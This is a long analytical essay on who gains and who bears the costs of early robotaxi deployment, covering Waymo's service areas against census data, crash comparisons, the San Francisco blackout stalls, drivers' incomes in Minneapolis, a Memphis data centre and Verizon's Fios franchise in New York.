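Moulds argues in *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility* that Waymo serves affluent neighbourhoods and does not operate in South or East Los Angeles. The article appears to date from spring 2025, so it is fairest to check this claim against Waymo's service area at that time.

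The claim about South Los Angeles was too strong. USC's main campus is there and had been in the service area since November 2024, and the extension to Inglewood had begun by the spring. However, a university and a stadium attract visitors from all over the region, so serving them differs from serving the residential streets further south.

The evidence better supports the claim about East Los Angeles. Descriptions of the service area from 2024 to 2026 put its eastern edge around downtown or Echo Park, both west of East Los Angeles. In July 2026, LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* listed Southeast Los Angeles and the two valleys among the places without service.

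Moulds compared a coverage map with a poverty map by eye and concluded that Waymo's area mostly matched the wealthier districts. The comparison has at least one mistake, since it counts Pasadena as served and Waymo's own descriptions do not include it. The article is right about a large gap on the east side but does not show what caused it, because the comparison cannot separate income from density or distance.

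### Dallas, San Diego and a different pattern in Atlanta

Waymo opened in Dallas in February 2026, serving 50 square miles of the city's centre. The area ran from Northwest Highway south to the Bishop Arts District and parts of South Dallas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas* (2026). The south of Dallas is poorer than the north and has more Black and Hispanic residents, and Waymo included only the parts of it nearest the centre. In the north, it covered University Park, one of the richest places in Texas.

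Waymo's first service area in San Diego covered 50 square miles, from Logan Heights, a poorer and mostly Hispanic neighbourhood near downtown, to the beaches. Within about two months of launch, Waymo added Clairemont, University City and La Jolla, bringing the total to about 90 square miles (The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026)). All three are in the north of the city, and La Jolla is among its most expensive districts. The announced additions did not include the poorer south-east.

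Atlanta is different because its service area crosses the city's main economic divide. Waymo's *Where you can go* describes service from South Atlanta through downtown to Buckhead, covering parts of the poorer, mostly Black south and the richer, whiter north. The same page lists North Nashville and Orlando's Parramore, historically Black neighbourhoods beside downtown. So Waymo does not simply avoid poor or Black neighbourhoods. Being near the centre seems to matter a great deal at launch.

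The older markets give the delay view some support. Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* (2026) estimated that in April 2026 Waymo's service areas covered about 315 square miles in Phoenix and 260 in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 25 to 65 in its newest cities. Phoenix and the Bay Area made up about half of Waymo's total service area. By late October, Waymo operated in 15 US metropolitan areas and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to MyNewsLA.

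Other operators have started in different kinds of places. Tesla began in Austin with about 20 square miles and took nearly a year to reach 245. Its Houston service area grew from 25 square miles in the spring of 2026 to roughly 250 by October. Liedtke (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis now open to anyone who wants a driverless ride* that Amazon's Zoox planned to open in Las Vegas and then San Francisco. Zoox began with short trips around the Las Vegas Strip. In Wuhan, Baidu's Apollo Go started its driverless service in 2022 in an outlying development zone where officials allowed it, and later moved towards the centre. A government that decides where testing may start can therefore reverse the usual expansion from the centre outwards.

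### Why a boundary falls where it does

California approved a much larger area for Waymo in August 2026, ten weeks before the company extended service to Torrance. The timing suggests that the wait for permission was one reason for the long pause in Los Angeles. The approval does not explain why Waymo went to the South Bay first, because it covered far more of Southern California than Waymo then chose to serve.

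Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's regulator, lists the conditions its system is designed to drive in. These include freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all times of day. The main exception is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo also tests the system in each new area before it removes the driver, so an area may not be ready even if service there is legally and technically possible.

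Avoiding freeways used to limit Waymo's expansion. In 2024, its cars in Los Angeles used only surface streets, which could make trips "longer and more costly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis open for business in Los Angeles*. A distant suburb is much less attractive to serve if each trip takes an hour on local roads. This limit is weaker now that Waymo offers freeway rides, which it introduced in three markets in November 2025 (Electrek).

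Robotaxis have to return to depots for charging, cleaning and repairs. In Dallas, the car-rental company Avis runs the depot for Waymo. The further a neighbourhood is from a depot, the more miles each car serving it drives empty at the start and end of its shift. This gives a company a reason to expand outwards from its existing depots, but Waymo does not publish enough about its depots to show how much they affect its service boundaries.

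Robotaxi companies have to negotiate access to airports separately. Axios reported that by June 2025 Waymo had mapped the roads around San Francisco International and was talking to local officials about serving it. In Los Angeles, the service area reached Westchester and Playa del Rey, next to LAX, but did not include the airport. Waymo added San Antonio's airport to its service in that city in October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Airport trips are valuable, so the prospect of a deal may encourage a company to serve nearby neighbourhoods.

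**Demand.** Waymo has been open about the role of money in its choice of cities. Waymo (2023) called Phoenix and San Francisco "two of the most lucrative and fastest-growing markets" for ride-hailing. The company has said much less about how it chooses areas within a city. Waymo (2025) noted that visitors who try the service often use the app to request it in their home cities. These requests have the same weakness as Google's sign-ups in Kansas City, because people who have already used the product are the most likely to ask for more of it.

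Income could affect where service expands through demand or separately from it, and nobody outside the company can currently tell which. East Los Angeles is more densely populated than Torrance and closer to downtown, so it would have been served first if only density and distance mattered. Possible reasons Torrance came first include lower spending on rides in East Los Angeles, fewer visitors there, the location of depots, and a biased forecast.

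Waymo may not be choosing districts simply by whether they would be profitable. Liedtke reported that it was still believed to be losing money in 2024. A company losing money may instead choose districts because driving there improves its software or because serving them appeals to investors. Waymo also had only about 100 cars in Los Angeles in January 2025 (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles’ freeways* (2025)), so every car it sent to a new district left one fewer for its existing customers.

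### How to lay a service map over census data

The best way to find out who lives inside a geofence is to combine its boundary with census data. No published study appears to have used this method to report the income and race of residents inside Waymo's Los Angeles geofence. The closest is Moulds' comparison by eye.

The method is not complicated. A researcher first traces the boundary and records its date. The next step is to lay it over small census areas, such as block groups, and work out how much of each one is inside. For any group of people, such as households with low incomes,

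share covered = Σ(aᵢ × nᵢ) ÷ Σnᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of people or households from that group in area i, aᵢ is the share of the area inside the boundary, and Σ means adding up over all the areas. If 1,000 low-income households live in a block group and 40% of its land is inside, the calculation counts 400 of them. This assumes that people are spread evenly. If the 40% is mostly a park, the true number could be close to zero, which is why small areas are better than large ones.

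*Analyzing Access to Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) Locations in California* (2026), a study of driving-licence offices, illustrates two problems with using the census figures. The income table gives percentages of households in ten brackets, so the researchers had to convert them into numbers of households before adding areas together. The seven race categories add up to the total population, but the source records Hispanic origin separately, so treating "Hispanic" as an eighth category would count Hispanic residents twice. The researchers also had to use the same list of areas for the coverage, income and race data so that percentages in different tables were comparable.

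The answer also depends on the comparison group. Suppose 25% of the people living in a service area have low incomes, compared with 30% in the city and 20% in the county. Poor residents are then under-represented relative to the city but over-represented relative to the county. The city is the better comparison for judging whether a company skipped nearby poor districts, while the county is better for judging who in the region has access.

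### Why area, residents, trips and waits disagree

Companies usually announce growth in square miles, which can be misleading. San Diego's area grew by 80%. If the first 50 square miles had 8,000 residents each and the next 40 had 4,000 each, the number of residents covered would have risen from 400,000 to 560,000, or only 40%. (These densities are illustrative.)

A robotaxi can serve a trip only if both ends are inside its service area. Suppose the area contains 40% of a city's homes and 40% of its destinations. If people travelled at random, it would cover only 16% of trips. Expanding to 50% of each would raise this to 25%. If the company instead put the extra 10% in a separate area and could not drive passengers between the two, the total would be 17%. Most real trips are short, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show why companies tend to extend an existing area rather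 than open a separate one. The need for both ends to be inside also explains why someone at the edge of the area gets less from the service than someone in the middle.

Under the square root law, if San Diego's fleet had stayed the same size while its service area grew by 80%, the average distance to the nearest idle car would have risen by about a third. So expanding a service area can lengthen waits for people who already had the service, unless the company adds cars.

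Tesla's Austin service is a more extreme case. In May 2026 it had roughly 44 cars for about 245 square miles, fewer than one for every five square miles. Even if all of them were idle and scattered at random, the nearest would be 1.2 miles from a rider on average. The same calculation gives 0.44 miles for Waymo in Los Angeles in early 2025, when it had 100 cars in 79 square miles. The two companies' areas can look similar on a map, but Electrek reported average waits of more than 15 minutes for Tesla and 5.7 minutes for Waymo, and most Tesla rides still had a safety driver.

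Waymo's ride totals don't show whether new rides came from new neighbourhoods or from more frequent use in the old ones. The company reported more than 450,000 paid rides a week in January 2026, when it was carrying paying passengers in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, and more than 500,000 in October, after it had opened in three more states. Both figures are minimums, so actual growth may have been faster.

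The service area can also change from hour to hour. Waymo says in its California filing that it may adjust where some or all of its cars operate, directs them away from road closures, and temporarily runs fewer near events such as parades. It halted service in parts of San Francisco during protests in June 2025. These precautions may be sensible, but a neighbourhood where Waymo often takes them would have worse service than the service map suggests.

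### Models of access to jobs

Several modelling studies estimate how many jobs people could reach if driverless services were widely available. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) calculates the share of jobs that people in each zone of the Chicago region could reach within 45 or 60 minutes. It compares two ways of redesigning public transport to work with shared driverless vehicles, only one of which aims for fairness between residents.

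When the design aimed for fairness, the extra gains in access were concentrated close to the centre of Chicago, in zones to the south and west. The northern and north-western suburbs gained less. The city's South and West Sides include many of its poorer neighbourhoods, so this suggests that the same technology can help different people depending on the planner's goal.

But the model assumes a public planner deciding for the whole region, including the suburbs, rather than a company starting with 50 or 120 square miles around downtown. If a zone gains 10% more jobs in the model, it would get none of that gain from a real service that does not go there.

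High fares were the obstacle in the modelling of Los Angeles and Atlanta that the Bipartisan Policy Center cited. If a poor neighbourhood is inside the service area but residents cannot afford two rides a day, a study that measures only travel time will overstate how much they benefit. The Manhattan model discussed earlier is closer to how companies behave, because its operator chooses which trips to serve.

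A more realistic study would put the actual geofence, waiting times and fares into such a model, then repeat the calculation each time the service area expands. Comparing each result with the result for full coverage would show how much access each neighbourhood loses because of the boundary.

### Who rides in Los Angeles

The best evidence on passengers comes from USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), which surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, while about 28% had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Waymo was the only driverless service open to the public there.

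The survey team recruits people to a standing panel and gives tablets to those without internet access, so the survey should miss fewer poor households than an online poll. A simple calculation puts the margin of error on the 5% figure at just over one percentage point either way, which is fine for an overall estimate. But 5% of 1,280 is only about 64 riders, too few to compare one neighbourhood with another.

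People aged 18 to 39 were more likely than older groups to have used a robotaxi, after adjustment for other characteristics. People with a bachelor's degree were also more likely than those without one to have used a robotaxi, even after adjustment for household income, so graduates' higher earnings do not fully explain the gap. It could reflect where graduates live, how they feel about new technology, or how often they go to the places Waymo serves.

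Non-Hispanic white and Black residents were more likely to have used a robotaxi than members of other racial or ethnic groups. One possible reason is that large Hispanic and Asian populations live in East and Southeast Los Angeles and the San Gabriel Valley, which had no service at the time of the survey. The survey summary does not compare people inside the service area with people outside it, so this remains a guess.

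The same problem affects the 5% figure. If a fifth of the county's residents lived inside the geofence and every robotaxi user was one of them, 25% of the residents inside it would have used one, close to the county-wide figure for Uber and Lyft. If half of the users lived elsewhere and rode only when visiting, the share would be 12.5%. The survey is therefore good evidence that few county residents had used a robotaxi, but not that few wanted to. Kyla Thomas, the survey's director, told LAist that use might rise as Waymo's coverage expands.

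Robotaxi users were otherwise much like Uber and Lyft users, so the new service may mostly be reaching people who already had a similar one. Perceptions of safety could change this. Among women, 21% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. For men, the figures were 25% and 23%. A woman who avoids Uber at night could therefore benefit from a robotaxi in a way that counting available rides wouldn't show.

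### Fares, wheelchairs and rural areas

In May 2026 Electrek put Waymo's fares at $1.36 to $1.43 a mile and Tesla's at about $0.81, which makes a five-mile trip around $7 with Waymo and $4 with Tesla. A lower fare doesn't help passengers who can't get a car, and Tesla's longer waits suggest that its passengers saved money but lost some time.

The evidence on how these fares compare with Uber and Lyft is weaker. At the 2024 launch in Los Angeles, the reviewer for InsideEVs expected Waymo to cost a little more than a comparable Uber, or about the same once the Uber passenger had tipped. The reviewer was extrapolating from rides in San Francisco, and prices may have changed in the two years since. A useful comparison would be to request the same trips from Waymo, Uber and Lyft at the same moment, as Brown did with Lyft, Uber and taxis, and to include trips from poorer neighbourhoods.

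InsideEVs also noted that the number of robotaxis does not rise with demand. A higher fare on Uber brings out more cars, but a higher robotaxi fare adds none in the short run unless some were parked at the depot. It mainly affects who gets the existing cars, and people with less money are more likely to go without a ride.

Passengers who use wheelchairs depend on human drivers. They can request a wheelchair-accessible van through Waymo's app in eligible service areas, but a partner company provides the van and a trained person drives it. The driverless part of the fleet has therefore grown faster than the part these passengers can use, and any saving on drivers' wages does not apply to their rides. In Los Angeles, people under 18 cannot hold an account, although they may ride with an adult who has one.

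Blind people have more to gain from the driverless cars themselves. Waymo's app works with screen readers, and passengers can find their car by making it honk or chime. The June 2025 extension brought the Braille Institute's Los Angeles campus into the service area, and the institute's chief executive, Jim Kales, welcomed the change in Wallpaper's *Waymo brings more self-driving cars to California*. Moving the boundary by a few streets can determine whether someone who cannot drive is able to make a regular journey.

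Rural residents have no comparable service. Waymo lists 30 US places where it operates, plans to operate or is driving, and all of them are large metropolitan areas. Its California filing includes rural roads in the approved design domain, so neither the road type nor the permit is the obstacle there. Low density is the more likely reason. If people in a town request two rides an hour and the nearest depot is 40 miles away, a car will spend most of its day waiting or driving empty.

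### What would show that the gaps are closing

The clearest evidence would be a dated record of every service-area boundary. Researchers could then pair each poor district with a richer one of similar density and at a similar distance from the edge, and count how many months each waited. If the poor districts usually joined at about the same time as the richer ones, income would not be the main reason for the order of expansion. If they waited consistently longer, researchers would still need to check whether depots, expected demand or freeway access explained the delay before concluding that the company was discriminating.

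Being added to the service area doesn't guarantee good service, so the company would also need to report waits, failed requests and trips per resident for each neighbourhood. Suppose a poorer district is added and its residents wait 14 minutes, while those in the older area wait six. The gap in availability has closed, but a large gap in quality remains. If the district's wait falls to eight minutes over the next year as more cars arrive, that would support the delay view. If it stays at 14, residents have access to the service but still wait much longer than people in the older area.

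Los Angeles is a fairly simple test because Waymo already has permission to expand there. If Waymo adds East and Southeast Los Angeles within the next two or three years, without a subsidy or a legal duty, their exclusion will look like a delay. It will be harder to call it a delay if Waymo opens in most of the other cities on its list before adding them.

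## Who bears the risks and costs of early deployment?

The cities that got robotaxis first have so far had most of the safety benefit and most of the stalled cars. Both affect people who never use the service. A pedestrian is safer if an approaching robotaxi brakes in time, and a bus passenger is late if one stops in front of the bus. Early deployment can also harm people far from the service area, such as ride-hailing drivers who lose fares or people who live beside a data centre.

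### Safety results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so people outside the car get much of the benefit.

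Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes avoided (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
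| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |

The last column is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the miles driven. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because human drivers crash much more often there, while Waymo's rate varies much less from city to city. A robotaxi therefore prevents more injuries per mile where human drivers crash more often, but a company choosing districts by revenue has no particular reason to start in those places.

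### How Waymo builds the human comparison

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excludes freeways, and divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven. Counting vehicles instead of crashes matters because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one car from its fleet.

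Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit each city.

The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its outskirts, and drive the same number of miles in each, for an average of four. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of five. Waymo makes this adjustment by reweighting the human figures across small map squares. It cannot yet do the same for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

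The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or in old cars. That average is the right comparison for measuring how Waymo changes the danger on today's streets, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also has no public data for comparing itself with taxi or Uber drivers, whose trips it is most likely to replace.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. IIHS researchers read the reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

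Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because IIHS had only about 555,000 miles to study there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate in the study, two crashes would be normal over that distance, so one more or fewer would change the result a lot. Many of Waymo's remaining crashes in San Francisco may be minor, which would explain why its advantage there is much larger for injuries than for crashes overall.

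IIHS counted only 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. It had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, notes that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their mileage. The good results are therefore evidence about Waymo, and people living among another company's robotaxis cannot assume they apply. The institute warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor robotaxis continuously as they spread, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

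None of these comparisons covers freeways, where Waymo has had trouble with roadworks. Around the end of May 2026, it suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area and three other places after a passenger said a car had driven through an active work zone.

### Does the safety gain reach the most dangerous streets?

Road deaths are unevenly distributed, as the figures on Black pedestrians cited earlier suggest. *Cars often keep people poor. Waymo could help*, an essay in favour of robotaxis, repeats claims that lower-income neighbourhoods in Washington, DC, have eight times as many traffic deaths as the city's wealthiest area, and that fast urban roads in low-income areas across the country have 300% more crashes than those in high-income areas. Both figures are second-hand, and neither is a reliable measure of risk. If the poorer Washington neighbourhoods have more residents or carry more through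 traffic, the difference in risk per person or per mile could be much smaller than eightfold.

The essay's argument is still persuasive. If robotaxis prevent four in five injury crashes, people on dangerous streets have the most to gain from them. But those people benefit only if the cars drive on their streets, and Waymo does not break down its results by neighbourhood income.

Researchers could do much of this themselves. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each small map square, along with human crashes and mileage. Someone could lay those squares over census data and calculate

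expected injury crashes avoided = Waymo miles × (human crash rate − Waymo crash rate)

for poor and rich areas separately. The weak point is Waymo's crash rate. A single square will have too few Waymo crashes to measure one, so the researcher would have to assume a citywide rate. Even so, the result would show whether the cars are doing most of their driving where human drivers injure the most people. The streets outside the service area would score close to zero, however dangerous they are.

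### San Francisco's power cut in December 2025

Crash figures do not include the harm a stopped car can cause. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's regulator that these requests began to overwhelm its staff at about 5 p.m. The company suspended the service at 5.55 p.m.

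Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. Some accounts mistakenly gave 1,593 as the number of cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the disruption its cars caused.

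Driverless cars that share software and a pool of remote operators can all get stuck at once, whereas a human driver who freezes at a junction blocks only that junction. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 829 cars in San Francisco had asked for help at once, and each request took a minute, the last car would have waited nearly 12 minutes, even with all 70 operators serving only that city.

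The city's transport agency, SFMTA, gave its side in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymos blocked the city's buses or trams, and one of these was 41 minutes late. Three affected the fire department:

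- At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- Near Natoma and 7th Streets, in the South of Market district, a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- In Chinatown, a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while an extra crew was on its way to a fire.

Emergency dispatchers also spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, the great majority of them unrelated to driverless cars. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance, so it is unclear whether the well-documented delay affected anyone's health.

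### Where the cars stopped, and who was in the way

These locations do not establish that poor neighbourhoods suffered most. Chinatown is a low-income district, but one blocked street there is too little evidence of a pattern. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, found that complaints to the city's information line matched the map of the power cut, and that many came from junctions on Fell, Oak and Market Streets. Those roads are busy, and a stalled car attracts more complaints on a busy road than on a quiet one.

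Waymo reports the details of its stops to the state regulator but treats them as confidential, so SFMTA has no record of where most of the 1,593 stops occurred or how long they lasted. If Waymo released the locations, researchers could check whether poor districts had more blocked roads than their share of Waymo's traffic would predict.

The clearest division that evening was between customers and everyone else on the same streets. A Waymo passenger could get out and walk. People on a blocked bus might have boarded miles away, perhaps outside the outage area, and the person waiting for the ambulance had no say.

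At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication gaps. It has updated the whole fleet to handle dead traffic lights better, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that the cars there ask for help less often. Cities that got the service later, such as Dallas, benefited from a fix made after San Francisco's residents had experienced the delays. A company has to learn about rare failures somewhere, but not everyone in the first city agreed to be exposed to them.

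### Blocked crews and other calls on public services

Emergency crews have had similar trouble elsewhere. In March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes an official who said the incident was "resolved quickly without a significant impact to patient care". In July the federal road-safety regulator told developers that some driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026). Ambulance crews also answer calls about passengers who turn out to be asleep.

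Some of these problems happen outside poor or crowded districts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but nobody was hurt, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

A CNN investigation gathered hundreds of reports of Waymos failing to give way to pedestrians, entering roadworks, driving into floods or obstructing emergency crews. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), which summarises the investigation, includes Waymo's reply that these are a tiny fraction of millions of rides. Waymo's point about frequency is fair, but it is hard to tell whether robotaxis have slowed emergency response overall, because a collection of complaints cannot give a rate and nobody has a good count of how often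 human drivers block ambulances. I expect the answer to depend heavily on rare bad days like 20 December.

### Traffic from empty cars

Robotaxis also use road space when they carry no passengers. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars drove 46% of their California miles, or about 40 million of 86.3 million, without a passenger on board. They drove these miles while waiting for requests, repositioning or going to a pick-up.

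Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human-driven Uber and Lyft cars travel more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, close to Waymo's 43% to 45% since mid-2025. Replacing an Uber trip with a Waymo trip therefore changes traffic very little. Replacing a private car trip adds traffic, because a Waymo that carries passengers for 54% of its miles drives about 9.3 miles to provide a five-mile journey.

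Those extra miles also reduce the safety gain. At Waymo's average rates for its five areas, a million five-mile journeys would involve about 19 injury crashes in private cars and about six in Waymos, a reduction of 67% rather than 82%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that runs anyway, the Waymo trip adds traffic and a small crash risk.

Statewide totals do not show which streets the empty cars use. Roads near depots and popular waiting spots probably get more than their share, and the people living there may not be the ones taking the rides. Waymo publishes map squares showing where its cars drive, but it does not separate empty miles from miles with passengers. If it did, researchers could compare the traffic in each neighbourhood with the rides its residents take.

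### Drivers' income and the Minneapolis dispute

Ride-hailing drivers could lose income even if they live far outside any area served by driverless cars. Minneapolis tried to prevent such losses before Waymo had carried a paying passenger there. On 1 October 2026, its council voted 7–6 to require a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car from October 2027. The monitor would need a driving licence and would earn at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026).

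Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the measure the next day. His office had called it "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city. On 15 October seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine they needed.

Supporters argued that thousands of drivers could lose work. Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), a podcast page that collects coverage of the dispute, cites a 2024 state study in which 61% of Minnesota's ride-hailing drivers were immigrants and 60% identified as Black or African American. The union-backed think tank North Star Policy Action estimated that about 12,000 drivers earn a total of $209 million a year. That averages roughly $17,400 each, which suggests that many drive part-time.

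The think tank's larger figure, $561 million in economic activity, is not an estimate of what Minnesota would lose. Estimating that loss would require predicting how many rides would shift to robotaxis, what drivers would earn instead, and how much passengers would save and spend locally. If drivers lost a fifth of their earnings to robotaxis, the direct loss would be about $42 million a year, before counting their income from any new work. Nobody had observed such a loss in Minneapolis, because the service had not started.

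Opponents of the ordinance included people who expected to benefit from driverless cars. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told the council that human drivers too often refuse passengers with guide dogs. Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban and pointed to nearly 500 road deaths in Minnesota in 2024. A paid monitor would protect some jobs but remove much of the saving that could lower fares.

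The state figures describe the drivers but do not show where they live. Many may live in suburbs, so the losses may not be concentrated in particular Minneapolis neighbourhoods. If officials used licensing records to publish the number of drivers in each postcode, comparing those numbers with a future service area would show how many drivers lose fares to a service they cannot use at home.

### A data centre in Memphis

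A data centre can separate burdens from benefits even more sharply, because its customers can be anywhere with an internet connection. In 2024 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, opened a large data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee, and installed gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity at first. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, counted 35 turbines from the air and said they were running without air permits.

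xAI's gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Residents of nearby Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution, objected to another source of it. xAI replied that its temporary turbines complied with the law. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions.

There is strong evidence of a new pollution source, but weaker evidence of how much it harmed residents. Tests the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Measuring the effect properly would require months of readings upwind and downwind of the turbines, as well as readings from before they started.

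Boxtown's residents can use Grok like anyone else, so the company has not left them out of the service. They simply get no more of the benefit than a user in another state, while breathing more of the exhaust. Electricity bills can spread costs in a similar way. If a utility spends $60 million on equipment for a data centre and recovers it equally from 400,000 other customers, each pays $150. If the data centre pays for its own equipment, they pay nothing. (These figures are illustrative.)

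### Who gains and who pays

| Effect | Who gains | Who pays | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes | Passengers and other road users where Waymo drives | Nobody directly, but places without the cars miss the gain | Well for Waymo's injury crashes by city; not for deaths, neighbourhood income or most other operators |
| Stalled cars | Nobody | Bus passengers, emergency crews and people waiting for them | Some incidents well documented; most locations and durations confidential |
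| Empty miles | Passengers, through shorter waits | People on the streets the empty cars use | Well for California as a whole; not by street |
| Lost driving work | Robotaxi companies, and passengers if fares fall | Ride-hailing drivers | Forecasts only in Minneapolis; drivers' home areas unknown |
| Data-centre pollution | Users anywhere, and the company | People living nearby | Turbines well documented; health effects poorly measured |

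## Do rules about where to serve change where companies go?

Legal duties have brought networks to places that companies had skipped. In the best-documented cases, though, the service came years late, after a government had sued the company or threatened to undo a merger. A signed duty has made a difference only if people at particular addresses can now get service that they would not have got otherwise.

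### Verizon's promise to wire all of New York

New York City licenses cable television companies, and in 2008 it used that power to get a fibre network. Verizon wanted to sell television over Fios, its fibre service, which also carries internet access. In return for a citywide licence, Verizon agreed to run fibre past every household in the five boroughs by 30 June 2014. If a resident requested service in a building that needed extra work, Verizon had six months or a year to connect it.

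Roest (2015), in *Oversight on the Verizon FiOS Franchise*, described how the city's technology department, which she ran, stopped trusting Verizon's progress reports. Verizon refused to share maps, citing confidentiality, so the city inspected places the company had listed as finished and found plenty of new fibre. But as Verizon's reported coverage approached 100%, more residents complained that it would not take their orders, and it told some that it had no plans to serve their buildings. The city began an audit in September 2014.

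| Date | Verizon's promise or claim | What the city found or did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Deadline for passing every household | Allowed three more months because of two hurricanes and a strike |
| November 2014 | Had passed every household | Residents still could not place orders at many addresses |
| December 2014 | Landlords were blocking access | Nearly 42,000 requests outstanding, about 75% of them for over a year |
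| 2016 | No change | In a sample of 52,000 addresses, 11% in upper Manhattan and 19% in central Brooklyn could get Fios within seven days, against 90% in Staten Island |
| 2017 | Had reached 2.2 million of about 3.1 million households | Sued for breach of contract |
| November 2020 | 500,000 more households by July 2023 | Settled the case |
| June 2023 | Fios available in all public housing | |

Verizon and the city disagreed about the word "passed", which the contract did not define. Verizon counted a home as passed if its fibre was close enough to connect the home in a reasonable time. Under that definition, a cable at a nearby junction could count as passing all the surrounding blocks, according to *Get Connected* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, the elected official who monitors city government. Roest preferred an industry definition that excludes any home the company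 cannot reach without laying substantial new cable. The city also pointed out that Verizon had told state regulators in 2008 that fibre would have to run past every residence.

The definition of coverage matters because a company can meet a loose one cheaply. If running a cable to the corner counts as passing a block of 200 homes, recorded coverage rises by 200 homes before any household can order the service.

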